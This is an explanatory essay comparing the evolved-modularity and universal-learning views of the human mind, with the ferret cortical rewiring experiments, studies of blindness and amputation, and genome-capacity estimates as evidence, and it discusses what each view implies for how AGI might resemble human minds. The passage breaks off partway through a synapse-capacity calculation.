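# Would artificial general intelligence differ from human minds in what is built in, or only in what it has learned?

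## Two views of the brain and what each predicts about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to learn and do the range of intellectual work that humans can. Whether such a system would think and want as people do depends partly on how much of the human mind is innate and how much is learned. Jacob Cannell's 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, published on the discussion forum LessWrong, contrasts two answers. The evolved modularity hypothesis holds that the mind consists largely of innate, specialised programs, each of which evolved to handle one kind of problem. The universal learning hypothesis holds that people learn nearly all their significant mental algorithms, and that only the learning and reward machinery, a rough architecture and a few simple circuits are innate. If the modular hypothesis is right, humans have a good deal of innate machinery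 that an AGI might lack. If the universal hypothesis is right, an AGI and a human might share a general way of learning and differ mainly in experience and scale.

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training it means making small changes to those strengths, over many examples, until its outputs improve. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. The rule that assigns the scores is called the reward function. A language model is a large neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, mostly text that people wrote.

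The debate also depends on the distinction between a learning algorithm, which is the procedure that changes a system in response to experience, and a trained model, which is the result of applying that procedure to a particular body of experience. Suppose an engineer makes two copies of an untrained network and trains one on recorded speech and the other on photographs. The same code adjusts the connections in both. After training, one copy can only transcribe speech, the other can only label photographs, and their connection strengths have little in common. The two systems learn in the same way but are very different once trained. An adult human mind is a trained model in this sense, so the claim that an AGI would be "like us" may be about how it learns or about what it has become, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

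### The mind as a set of evolved programs

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides gave the modular account its standard form. They were arguing against what they called the Standard Social Science Model, which holds that nearly all mental content comes from outside, through a few general mechanisms ("learning", "imitation", "the capacity for culture") that work the same way whatever the subject. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992) argues that the mind is a set of evolved information-processing mechanisms, and that many of these are each specialised for one adaptive problem and must have information about that problem built in. An adaptive problem is one that recurred in a species' history and whose solution affected reproduction. For human ancestors, these problems included judging distance, recognising faces, avoiding predators,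 acquiring a grammar, choosing mates and noticing when their children needed help.

Tooby and Cosmides give seven arguments against a mind made of general learners. The one most relevant to AGI starts from the premise that a learner must be able to tell success from failure. Success at judging depth has nothing in common with success at avoiding infection. The only thing that unites all the tasks is their effect on reproduction, which no animal can observe while deciding what to do. They conclude that many standards of success must be built in. Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, make the same point with dung. A female dung fly approaches it to lay her eggs, while a human backs away because it is a source of disease for humans. The difference comes from the animals' circuits, since nothing in the dung determines which response is appropriate.

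Tooby and Cosmides also argue that some useful responses depend on facts an individual could never learn from experience. Pregnancy sickness, on the account they cite, protects a fetus from harmful substances, and the aversion to incest between people who grew up together prevents inbreeding. Natural selection could produce these responses because it kept the designs that did better over thousands of generations. Tooby and Cosmides add that different problems need incompatible machinery, since what makes a food nutritious is not what makes a person a good mate.

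Other arguments are about efficiency. A general learner has to discover by trial and error, some of it fatal, what a specialised learner has from the start. As a problem becomes more general, the number of possibilities grows until a learner without guidance cannot sort through them. Formal analyses of language acquisition seemed to show that no known general method could derive a grammar from the sentences children hear. Evolution could also always add a specialised mechanism to a general learner without removing anything, so the mixed design should do at least as well as the purely general one.

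The argument from success and failure seems sound, but it supports less than is claimed for it. It shows that an animal needs built-in standards of good and bad, but not that it needs built-in knowledge of how to meet them. As far as this argument goes, an animal that finds dung disgusting, and water pleasant when thirsty, could learn everything else. The examples of pregnancy and incest also involve aversions, so they too are evidence for built-in motives. The efficiency arguments do support innate knowledge of particular domains, but they show only that a learner needs some guidance, not how much. In 1992 nobody had a general learner that worked well enough to find out.

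Tooby and Cosmides do accept that general learning exists. They hold that general mechanisms become useful once many specialised ones surround them and divide the world into manageable problems. Following William James, they argue that humans are flexible because they have more instincts than other animals. They describe a mind built by adding together modules for faces, the mechanics of rigid objects, tool use, fear, friendship, grammar, and so on.

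The best-known popular statement of this view is the psychologist Steven Pinker's book *How the Mind Works*. *So How Does the Mind Work?* (Pinker, 2005), which defends the book, describes the mind as a system of "organs of computation". In this account, people have faculties for reasoning about space, number, probability, logic, physical objects, living things, artifacts and other minds, along with emotions suited to physical and social life. Each faculty comes with assumptions that rule out pointless lines of thought. For example, people consider a neighbour's opinions and wants when predicting what she will do, but only consider properties such as size and shape when predicting where a rock will bounce. Like organs of the body, these faculties overlap and share parts. The idea of an artifact, for instance, combines a physical object with somebody's purpose. Pinker thinks there are only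 about two dozen emotions and reasoning faculties in total.

### What "module" means

That last remark answers a charge from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose book *The Modularity of Mind* had given the word "module" its technical sense. Fodor (1983) wrote in the tradition of faculty psychology, which explains behaviour as the product of distinct mental mechanisms working together. His modules were narrow, fast and automatic. Above all, they were encapsulated, meaning that information elsewhere in the mind cannot influence how they work. The usual example is a visual illusion in which a person who has measured two lines and knows they are equal still sees one as longer. Fodor thought perception and language worked roughly like this but general reasoning did not.

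Pinker's faculties are different. Each specialises in a kind of problem and may draw on information from anywhere. In *Modularity in Cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban (2006) complain that critics of evolutionary psychology kept showing that some mental process was not automatic or not encapsulated, and wrongly concluding that it was not specialised. Barrett and Kurzban want "module" to mean only functional specialisation. Under that definition, they doubt that it is useful to ask whether a system is modular, and would rather ask what it computes. The claim that modules make up most or all of the mind is called "massive modularity", a phrase that comes from the anthropologist Dan Sperber. Sperber (2001) himself describes the claim as an extremist thesis in *In defense of massive modularity*.

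The clarification did not end the dispute. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, argue that the two camps were describing the mind at different levels. On their account, Fodor's modules make sense given a central "I" that does the thinking and cannot see into certain processes. Evolutionary psychologists describe mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and at that level there is no central "I" for anything to be sealed off from. Pietraszewski and Wertz recommend dropping the word "modularity". Some critics regard "functional specialisation" as a retreat to a claim so weak that it is true of everything.

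A specialised mechanism need not be innate, which matters for the comparison with AGI. Training made the speech and photograph networks in the earlier example highly specialised. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2018) argues that imitation, mind reading (working out what others think and want) and language are "cognitive gadgets", specialised mechanisms that each child's general mechanisms build from information in the surrounding culture. Literacy is the clearest example, since people plainly pass it on by teaching, but Heyes extends the pattern to abilities that evolutionary psychologists regard as instincts. On this account, a gadget spreads when the people who have it gain more students, even if they don't have more children.

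If Heyes is right, a list like Pinker's could describe the adult mind accurately and still be a poor guide to what is innate. The same caution applies to Pinker's evidence from neurological disorders that leave a person unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise other objects. When a reader raised a similar objection under Cannell's essay, Cannell answered that once a brain has learned something in a particular place, damage to that place damages what it learned. Both hypotheses would therefore predict that a stroke can cause face blindness. Pinker also mentions genetic disorders that impair some abilities more than others. These are harder to explain this way, though a gene might produce an uneven deficit by disturbing how a general learner develops.

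### Cannell's universal learner

According to Cannell, the hypotheses differ in how much of the information in our specialised mental algorithms they attribute to the genome and how much to learning during life. He defines an untrained universal learner by three components. The first is a prior over possible models of the world, or equivalently over programs. A prior is a built-in tendency to favour some conclusions before seeing any data. The second is an initial utility function, which serves as a reward function. The third is the learning algorithm. The machine takes in a stream of observations and puts out a stream of actions. At each step it revises the weight it gives to the programs it might run, favouring those with higher expected utility, and in this way it programs itself. Before it has learned anything, the machine contains a small amount of code for the learning machinery and,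 almost everywhere else, noise.

A little notation helps here. Let P be the prior, U the initial utility function, L the learning algorithm and D everything the machine goes on to experience. The mind that results depends on all four:

M = L(P, U, D)

Cannell claims that in humans P is very small compared with M. He allows that one could put any amount of innate ability into the prior, but expects the true amount to be tiny. He says that the adult mind is 99.999% a product of culture, but gives no calculation for this figure. He expects a small prior partly because the genome has limited room, copying extra code takes energy, and simple solutions are easier for selection to find. He concedes that building in useful algorithms would have an evolutionary advantage, and that the balance is hard to quantify. He relies more on experiments, such as the one in which surgeons redirected ferrets'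 visual nerve fibres to the auditory cortex, and on the success of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. By 2015, deep learning had overtaken hand-designed systems in vision and speech recognition while starting from very little built-in knowledge.

The reader who raised brain damage also used this last piece of evidence to argue the opposite. Networks of that period needed enormous collections of labelled images, or days of continuous play at a simple video game, to reach skills that people learn from far less. If humans learn more from less data, perhaps they start with stronger priors. This is a good objection, and it means the two hypotheses should differ on sample efficiency (how much a learner achieves from a given amount of data).

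Cannell also rules out some observations as tests. He argues that a brain's failure to learn something proves little, because an old, slow computer may fail to finish a calculation and still be a general-purpose computer. He also does not count systematic errors in human reasoning as evidence of innate algorithms, since they may be failures of education. Each exclusion is reasonable on its own, but together they make the hypothesis rather hard to disprove. This is a reason to prefer experiments that control what a young brain or a network experiences over arguments from what adults can and cannot do.

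### Four kinds of innate content

"Innate" covers several things, and the two camps disagree about some more than others. A mind may start with a learning algorithm, which is the set of rules by which it changes, and an architecture, which is the large-scale plan of its parts. It may also start with knowledge of particular domains, such as the fact that solid objects do not pass through each other. It may have drives, the built-in components of its reward function, such as thirst or the wish for company, and fixed reflexes, such as blinking at a puff of air.

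Everyone in this debate accepts an innate learning algorithm and some reflexes. Cannell compares the reflexes and other simple circuits to a computer's operating system. They disagree about innate domain knowledge, of which Tooby, Cosmides and Pinker posit a lot and Cannell very little. On drives, Cannell is already some way towards the other side. He says that most of the genome's complexity goes into the learning machinery and its reward circuitry. In his account, infants are born with taste detectors, a simple scheme of which tastes are good, and a simple fear response. Learning refines their tastes and fears, so that an adult can enjoy coffee and beer. When he called the rewiring evidence decisive against evolved modularity, he added "at least for the cortex", and much of the machinery of drives and reflexes lies outside the cortex. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022),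 the neuroscience and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes develops this qualification into a compromise. He takes universal learning as the starting point for the cortex and several other large structures, and evolved modularity for the hypothalamus and brainstem.

Cannell's definition does not support the claim that humans and AGIs would differ only in their data. He does write of data that "in the end it is all that matters", but his surrounding examples vary only D and hold P, U and L fixed. In them, the same universal learner becomes a visual system when trained on images and a speech recogniser when trained on speech. An AGI with a different reward function would differ from humans in U, whatever it read or saw. It would probably end up with different data as well, because a learner that acts chooses much of its own experience. For example, an infant that likes looking at faces will see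 more faces than one that does not.

### From the brain to the machine

Even if neuroscientists established which hypothesis is right, we could not infer from that alone what an AGI will be like, because both hypotheses are about brains and an AGI is something people build. Each argument about AGI therefore also needs a premise about its builders.

The universal learning argument depends on builders arriving at a learning algorithm similar to the brain's and training it on similar data. Cannell writes that an AGI "could—by default" end up with a mind in the human range because its builders will run similar general-purpose algorithms on the same general body of data. He expects the algorithms to be similar because he considers a universal learner a kind of natural ideal, which engineers will reach whether or not they study brains. Universality alone is not enough to support the argument, because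 two machines that can both learn anything in principle may differ so much in speed and in how much data they need that they learn quite different things in practice. Cannell himself says that differences of quantity can become, in effect, differences of kind.

A better argument for his view is that the algorithms may not need to match closely. Researchers have found that many different learning algorithms, trained on suitable sensory data, develop features like those in the cortex. If that holds generally, what a system learns depends much more on its data than on the details of its algorithm. But the finding concerns sensory features, so it is weaker evidence about concepts, and weaker still about motives.

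Similar data is also a hard condition to meet. Cannell's formula for a humanlike mind is to train a universal learner on the real world in a humanlike body. He expects the same learner in a dolphin's body to rely on echolocation. A learner trained only on chemical structures or stock prices would get its data from our world but share very little of our experience of it.

The modular argument holds only if builders neither copy the modules nor have a learner acquire them from human data. Copying is possible, at least in part. In the late 1990s Tomaso Poggio and colleagues built HMAX, a computer model of biological vision. It had a preset hierarchy of modules, with some feature detectors fixed in advance and a little learning added. Builders who accepted the modular account might well engineer more of the human modules in the same way.

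The more serious gap concerns what a system could acquire from data. If people have an innate grammar mechanism, it shapes the sentences they write, and training a network to predict those sentences pushes it to reproduce the resulting patterns, whether or not anyone understands where they came from. Tooby and Cosmides maintain that evolved mechanisms generate part of the content of human culture, including what people pass on in language. On their account, then, a system that learned from human culture would be learning partly from the products of human modules. Language models have made it a practical question whether such a system would also acquire anything like the modules or only learn to imitate their output well.

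Either kind of brain is therefore compatible with either kind of AGI. Even if people are universal learners, they could build a mind unlike their own by using a different algorithm, unfamiliar data or a reward that no animal ever had. And they could build a recognisably human mind from their own books and conversations even if they are collections of evolved programs. The table shows what each hypothesis implies if its premise about the builders is true.

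| | Universal learning, if builders use a similar algorithm and similar data | Evolved modularity, if builders neither copy the modules nor train on human data |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Broadly brain-like: a general learner with a small prior | Unlike the brain, since engineers must design each mechanism or find a substitute |
| Knowledge | Concepts much like ours, with gaps where the training had gaps | Uneven, and weakest where evolution gave humans a head start, as with faces, grammar and other people's intentions |
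| Motives | Whatever the reward function and the training produce; human-like only if both are | No human emotions or social motives unless someone builds them in |
| Scale | Any advantage over humans comes mainly from more content and more computing power | More data and computing power do not supply the missing mechanisms, so progress waits on new designs |
| Safety | Builders steer the outcome through training and upbringing, and must still solve the problem of giving the system good values | Builders cannot rely on shared intuitions and must specify what humans take for granted |

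Some entries are better supported than others. The entry on scale under universal learning comes from Cannell, who endorses the economist Robin Hanson's view that superintelligent systems would get their abilities mostly from vast content and computing resources, and only a little from new architecture. The entries in the modular column are mostly inferences, since Tooby, Cosmides and Pinker were writing about people and did not forecast AGI.

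The two columns are closer in the row on motives than their other disagreements suggest. Tooby and Cosmides hold that no general learner could supply its own motives, and Cannell gives his learner a utility function before it has learned anything. The argument that a mind drawn from the huge space of possible minds would lack human kindness depends mainly on this row. Showing that the cortex is entirely a universal learner would not answer that argument, because somebody would still have to choose the reward function.

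## Ferrets whose eyes were wired to the hearing part of the brain

The cortex is the outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Signals from the eyes reach it mainly in the primary visual cortex, at the back, and signals from the ears in the primary auditory cortex, at the side. If evolution gave each area its own specialised program, the auditory area would process visual signals with a program built for sound. But it should learn to handle them much as the visual area does if the cortex is a general learner. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this by rewiring ferrets' brains so that signals from the eyes reached the auditory cortex, and published their two best-known results in 2000.

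Most of the fibres that serve vision run from the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye, to a relay in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Cells there send their own fibres on to the visual cortex. Hearing has a separate relay. The surgeons operated on newborn ferrets, before fibres from the thalamus had reached the developing cortex. They destroyed some of the retina's usual targets and cut the tract that brings sound signals to the auditory relay, and retinal fibres then grew into the vacant relay on their own. The surgeons left the route from the auditory relay to the auditory cortex alone, but changed the activity travelling along it. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* traces the approach to Schneider's work on newborn hamsters, which Frost developed further in hamsters and Sur in ferrets.

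### What the auditory cortex became

Many cells in a normal visual cortex respond best to edges at one angle, and neighbouring cells respond best to similar angles. The patches of cells for all the angles meet at points called pinwheel centres, like the spokes of a wheel. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, looked for the same arrangement in the auditory cortex of rewired ferrets. They showed the animals striped patterns, imaged activity across the surface of the cortex, and recorded from single cells.

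Individual cells were as sharply tuned to angle as cells in normal visual cortex, with no statistically significant difference between the two. Rewired auditory cortex also had a map of preferred angles, but it was coarser, with 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre against 4.5 in normal visual cortex, and its patches were larger and less regularly spaced. Sharma and colleagues also injected a tracer to see which cells were connected to a given spot. A single injection marked about four clusters of connected cells in normal auditory cortex and about twelve in rewired auditory cortex. Visual cortex also had about twelve, though the clusters in rewired cortex were larger and less regular.

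Roe, Pallas and colleagues had earlier found a map of visual space in the same area, which they described in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*. This is surprising because the area normally represents the cochlea, the organ that detects sound, which is effectively a line of receptors ordered by pitch. After rewiring, it represented the retina, which is a surface. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999), in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, reported that rewiring also changed the links between the brain's two hemispheres, although the fibres from thalamus to cortex stayed as they were.

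### Whether the animals could see with it

A map in the cortex helps an animal only if the rest of its brain can interpret the signals. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested this in ferrets with only one rewired hemisphere. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains the experiment in plain terms. Each hemisphere handles the opposite half of the visual field, so light on one side of the animal went to normal visual cortex and light on the other side went to auditory cortex. The experimenters trained the ferrets to go left for a light on the normal side and right for a sound. When they then showed a light on the rewired side, the ferrets went left, although they would have gone right if they had experienced it as a sound.

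A reader of Cannell's essay suggested that in such cases the brain might route the new signals to its original visual areas, which are still there. The experimenters had partly addressed this possibility by destroying tissue in the trained animals. Makin and Krakauer (2023) recount in *Against cortical reorganisation* that destroying the visual relay on the rewired side did not significantly change how well a ferret responded to light. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex nearly abolished the response to light but spared the response to sound. The auditory cortex was therefore necessary for the response to light, but these results do not rule out that it passed some of its signals on to visual areas.

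Through the rewired pathway, the ferrets could tell wide stripes from narrow ones, but they could not resolve stripes as fine as the normal pathway could. Sur told MIT News that the rewired cortex had a "less graceful organization" than visual cortex. Cannell suggests that crude surgery might explain the shortfall. The auditory cortex might also have a modest amount of built-in structure that suits sound better than sight. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

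### Why Cannell thought this decisive

The physiologist Vernon Mountcastle had argued in the 1970s that the cortex has much the same structure everywhere. Its layers, and the small columns of cells running through them, look broadly alike in areas that do very different things. He proposed that these areas all perform the same basic operation, and that one processes sight and another sound because they are connected to different things. Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces the universal learning hypothesis to this idea. Jeff Hawkins's 2004 book *On Intelligence* presented the ferrets as evidence for a single cortical learning algorithm, and Cannell thinks the book helped bring that idea to AI researchers.

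Cannell called this evidence decisive against the claim that particular regions of cortex rely on complex innate circuitry for particular tasks. If the auditory cortex came with complex circuitry for sound, changing its input should not make it develop angle-tuned cells and a map of visual space. This is a good argument against that claim for the areas Sur's group tested. It does not require the cortex to be exactly uniform, and Cannell accepts that motor, sensory and association areas differ somewhat in their small-scale wiring and that motor cortex has some unusually large output cells.

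Generalizing from these areas to the whole cortex is harder to justify. Another reader of the essay pointed out that primary visual and auditory cortex might be interchangeable with each other but not with other areas, since both have to extract patterns from an orderly stream of signals from a sense organ. The reader asked whether anyone had seen cortex switch to a drastically different purpose, and Cannell could not recall a clear case.

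### Echoes and grammar in the visual cortex of blind people

Evidence from humans partly answers that question. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. In Cannell's account, brain scans by Thaler and colleagues in 2011 showed that these people process the echoes mostly in what would otherwise be visual cortex. He gives this case particular weight because echolocation is an active skill. People have to learn all of it, including how to coordinate the clicks with very fast listening. He also cites a device that lets blind users acquire a primitive kind of vision by turning camera images into patterns on the tongue.

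Echolocation resembles sight, since both locate objects in space. Language has much less in common with sight. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people born blind decided whether something they heard was a real word, judged its meaning, or produced a verb to go with a noun. These tasks activated their visual cortex, but similar tasks did not activate it in sighted people. The activity was stronger for sentences with more complex grammar, and people with more of this activity did better on grammatical tasks. *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (2017) reports that the same cortex also responds to the difficulty of equations. "Pluripotent" here means able to develop any of a wide range of unrelated functions.

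Activity in the visual cortex does not prove that it contributes to these tasks, so researchers have disrupted it with magnetic pulses through the skull. Pulses at the back of the head doubled blind people's errors in reading Braille and, in another experiment, impaired their processing of word meanings. Makin and Krakauer are wary of both results because the effects of such pulses spread to other parts of the brain. They also find it suspicious that pulses at the back of the head disrupted Braille reading more than pulses over the touch area for the reading hand did.

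The age at which people lose their sight also matters. Jiang, Stecker and colleagues (2016), in *Early Blindness Results in Developmental Plasticity for Auditory Motion Processing*, compared people who went blind early, people who went blind late, people who had regained their sight, and sighted people. Early blindness raised the response to moving sounds in an area that normally handles visual motion, and lowered it in part of the auditory cortex. Losing or regaining sight later in life had no discernible effect on either area. This fits the ferret experiments, in which the surgery has to be done at birth.

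### Makin and Krakauer's objection

Makin and Krakauer argue that neuroscientists have misread much of this evidence. In their view, cortex counts as reorganised only if an area gets a new input, performs a computation that it does not perform in a normal brain, and so contributes to behaviour. They think experience usually only strengthens connections and abilities that were already present, within a genetic blueprint, and that a piece of cortex could not have taken on just any function at any age.

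Makin and Krakauer accept that the ferrets had a new input, though an artificial one, and that new responses appeared. They object that the animals in the behavioural test only had to notice a light, which required a general ability to detect signals but not cells tuned to angle. They add that the original experimenters favoured a similar explanation, in which the primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive. They also doubt that the experiment would have worked if the visual signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which lacks the basic layout that the sensory areas share.

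This objection weakens the inference from sensory areas to the cortex as a whole, but it does less damage to Cannell's argument than it might seem to. Mountcastle proposed that seeing and hearing share an operation, which is hard to reconcile with the view that each sense has its own innate program. The test with stripes of different widths also required the ferrets to do more than notice a light, although it did not show that they relied on the angle map.

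*Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* reports that some cells in the auditory cortex of normal ferrets already respond to light, so the rewired ferrets' abilities may not have been entirely new. Sharma and colleagues found no visual response when they imaged the primary auditory cortex of two normal ferrets, but their method measures the combined activity of many cells and could miss a few scattered ones. Such cells would still not explain the angle map. Retinal fibres can also grow to abnormal targets without surgery, as Hunt (2005) found in mice born deaf (*Aberrant retinal projections in congenitally deaf mice*).

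Deaf cats, whose brains had not been surgically rewired, give Makin and Krakauer better support. In one set of experiments, deaf cats were better than hearing cats at locating objects far out to the side and at detecting motion. Researchers then temporarily switched off parts of the auditory cortex by cooling them. Cooling an area that normally locates sounds removed the deaf cats' advantage in locating objects, but did not affect the vision of hearing cats. The area seems to have kept its task of locating things, using sight instead of hearing. Cooling the primary auditory cortex, which handled sight in the ferrets, had no significant effect on the deaf cats' vision, so it did not handle sight in them. The most likely reason is that surgeons had supplied the ferrets' auditory relay with fibres from the eye, whereas deafness alone gave the cats no comparable input.

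Blind people show a similar pattern. One brain area that responds when sighted people see body parts also responds when blind or sighted people feel moulds of hands. Some children with dense cataracts from birth had them removed as late as age twelve. They could see something immediately and were susceptible to at least one standard visual illusion, which would be odd if their visual cortex had been fully converted to other functions. Makin and Krakauer admit that these children may have had a little sight before surgery.

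### Replies from the study of blindness

In response to this argument, Xiao and colleagues accept the three requirements as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense, and do not claim that anyone has conclusively shown an entirely new computation. But they think that strengthening existing inputs cannot explain why visual cortex responds selectively to certain tasks and to their difficulty. Makin and Krakauer had already argued that experiments with complex tasks leave many alternative explanations open.

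Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024), in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*, make the bolder claim that the same infant cortex can develop very different functions, depending on its inborn connections and on experience. Some of the evidence comes from a study of newborns by Tian and her colleagues (2024), who measured which brain regions rose and fell in activity together at rest in 475 sighted infants, 30 blind adults and 50 blindfolded sighted adults. In this respect, the infants' secondary visual areas resembled those of blind adults more than those of sighted adults. Vision apparently produces the usual adult pattern, and without it the early pattern largely persists. However, the infants already resembled sighted adults in the balance between left and right in the links from visual to frontal cortex. Blindness altered that balance, perhaps because the area was recruited for language.

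Makin and Krakauer could accept much of this, since connections present at birth are the kind of existing structure they have in mind. The two sides differ mainly over how many functions a patch of infant cortex could have served. If its latent abilities include grammar as well as vision, "latent capacity" and "pluripotency" seem to mean the same thing. If they include only locating things, detecting motion and recognising shapes through different senses, then evolution has fixed the areas' tasks more firmly than Cannell allows. *Neuroplasticity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes the question as still disputed.

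### Body maps before and after amputation

A strip of cortex called the primary somatosensory cortex contains a map of the body, with the hand next to the face. *Brain (re)organisation following amputation* describes older experiments in which researchers cut off nerve input from a monkey's arm and later found that the hand area responded to touch on the lower face. Neuroscientists commonly concluded that the face had taken over the hand's area.

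Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, tested that conclusion on people. The group, which includes Makin, scanned three adults twice before a planned arm amputation, then three and six months after it. They scanned one again after a year and a half, and another after five years. In the scanner, the participants tapped each finger and pursed their lips. After the amputation, they still felt a phantom hand and tried to move its fingers.

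The map of the hand stayed where it had been. A computer program trained to identify finger movements from the earlier scans could also identify phantom movements from the final ones. Its accuracy was 90, 67 and 89 per cent for the three participants, well above chance in each case. Lip activity did not spread into the hand area. Schone and colleagues point out that earlier experimenters could not ask a monkey to move a missing finger. They could only test the remaining body parts, so they assigned the hand area to whichever part produced the strongest response.

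Three people are a small sample, and the scans hinted that signals for individual fingers had become slightly less distinct. Some newer studies also report changed maps. *Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps* found altered finger maps in 21 patients with repaired nerves, but attributes this mainly to nerve fibres growing back in the wrong places and suggests that the cortex itself may have stayed largely stable. *Ipsilateral inhibitory rTMS restores interhemispheric motor cortex balance* reports enlarged motor maps of the remaining limb in two amputees. This fits the older view better, but the study's design could not distinguish between the two accounts.

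All three of Schone's participants were adults, which matters more for Cannell's view. A stable map in an adult may be innate, or it may have been learned over decades of using a hand. Universal learning does not require a brain to discard what it has learned as soon as the input stops. People born without a hand are more informative, and their maps do differ. *Global remapping of the sensory homunculus emerges early in childhood development* found that their activity for the foot, leg and torso had shifted towards the area of the missing hand, although the foot is normally far from the hand on the map. The amputation study is therefore strong evidence against a wholesale takeover in adults, but it provides little evidence about how the map first forms.

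### Why the same areas appear in the same places

Anatomists have known for a century that the specialised areas of the cortex lie in nearly the same places in everyone. Cannell concedes that this seems to favour evolved modularity. The reader who proposed the rerouting explanation added that the units of an artificial network specialise differently each time an engineer trains it from a new random starting point. We might expect a general-purpose cortex to vary from person to person in the same way, yet even the division of labour between the left and right hemispheres is fairly consistent.

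Cannell answered that much of the pattern could be "just geography". Fibres from the eyes pass through the same relay to the same area in everyone, so that area becomes visual. Long connections are slow and use more resources, which gives each function a best location, whereas the units within a layer of an artificial network can swap roles without any loss. He allowed that there might also be some preloading, such as activity before birth that gives the visual system a rough template of a face.

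This answer is convincing for the primary senses, because when Sur's group moved the input, much of the function moved with it. It also fits some of the evidence on language. When a stroke around birth damages the left hemisphere, language can develop in the matching areas on the right, which have similar connections and, according to Makin and Krakauer, already play some part in language in most people. It explains less well why language usually favours the left, since the two hemispheres look so alike. Any explanation based on wiring would need small innate differences between them.

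Consistent input cannot explain everything either. Xiao and colleagues report that in people born without eyes, the connections between early visual areas still follow the layout of a retina, even though those areas never received a signal from one. That layout must come from the genome or from activity that arises within the developing brain. This is compatible with Cannell's hypothesis, which includes a rough innate architecture, but the architecture must be more detailed than "rough" suggests.

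### Which innate content the experiments test

The experiments mainly test one of the four kinds of innate content, domain knowledge, and only the part of it that would be stored in sensory cortex. They make it unlikely that primary auditory cortex comes with detailed instructions for sound, or that tuning to angles needs instructions found only in visual cortex. They do not show whether people are born expecting objects to be solid or other people to have intentions. The evidence from blindness is more relevant to such abilities because it includes language, but it concerns where in the brain language can develop, not how much of it a child must learn.

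The experiments also provide evidence that some of the brain's architecture is innate. Inborn connections largely determine which area receives which signals, and the results from deaf cats suggest that these connections also predispose an area to a particular task. Similar results in two areas make it plausible that they share a learning algorithm, but none of these experiments measured the rule by which connections change.

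The experiments did not examine drives or reflexes. The surgeons changed the route that visual signals took to the cortex and did not try to change what the ferrets wanted. The behavioural test relied on the ferrets' existing motives, since researchers can train an animal to go left for a light only if there is already something it wants or would rather avoid.

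## How much of a mind the genome can specify

The ferret experiments dealt only with sensory cortex. The size of the genome limits what can be innate in any part of the human cortex, but it rules out much less than it seems to. A simple calculation correctly shows that the genome is far too small to describe the brain's wiring, which seems to mean that no part of the cortex could come with detailed instructions for anything. Cannell treats this as strong support for universal learning.

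### The genome and the wiring diagram

A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. Each base pair in DNA is one of four kinds, so it can hold two bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits

The human genome can hold about 775 megabytes of information. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compares this capacity to about an hour of streaming video.

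Neurons connect to each other at junctions called synapses, and a human brain has very roughly 100 trillion of them. Suppose someone wanted to list, for each neuron, all the neurons it connects to. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so picking out one target among 86 billion neurons takes log₂(86 billion), or about 36 bits. The whole list would take:

100 trillion × 36 bits = 3.6 quadrillion bits

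This is nearly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and it leaves out how strong each connection is.

Some of these inputs are uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the figure of 86 billion neurons comes from the brains of four men. A second group used the same method on five women and got an average of 67 billion, and he thinks the data support only a range of 61 to 99 billion. But either extreme would change the number of bits needed to name a target by half a bit at most. The number of synapses matters more, since the total is proportional to it. Leaving out the order of each neuron's targets, which does not matter, could also save about a quarter of the space. No correction of this kind comes close to a factor of 600,000. The true gap is probably larger, because much of the genome serves the rest of the body, and Cannell expects most of the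 brain's share to be used for the machinery of neurons and synapses.

A genome has enough room to specify every connection in a very small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a table of every possible connection among them would need about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome can hold up to 200 million bits.

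The human genome therefore cannot contain a wiring diagram. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller told Cannell in a 2022 online exchange that nobody in this debate thinks it does. He added that the genome doesn't specify the position of every cell in the heart either, yet the heart develops without learning.

### What the figure of 99.999% measures

Cannell claimed that the adult mind is 99.999% a product of culture "in terms of algorithmic information". The algorithmic information in something is the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. In the exchange with Miller, Cannell compared the roughly 10¹⁵ bits that synapses in the cortex and cerebellum can store with the roughly 10⁹ bits in the genome, and concluded that most cognitive complexity must be learned.

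We can redo this comparison with a measured value for the capacity of a synapse. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus, which is involved in memory. They looked for pairs of synapses that one nerve fibre had made on the same branch of another cell. The two synapses in such a pair have had the same history of activity, so any difference in size indicates how imprecisely the brain sets their strength. In 17 pairs from three animals, the two sizes were nearly identical, although sizes across the whole block varied 60-fold. Bartol and colleagues concluded that a synapse can have about 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits.

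100 trillion × 4.7 bits = 470 trillion bits

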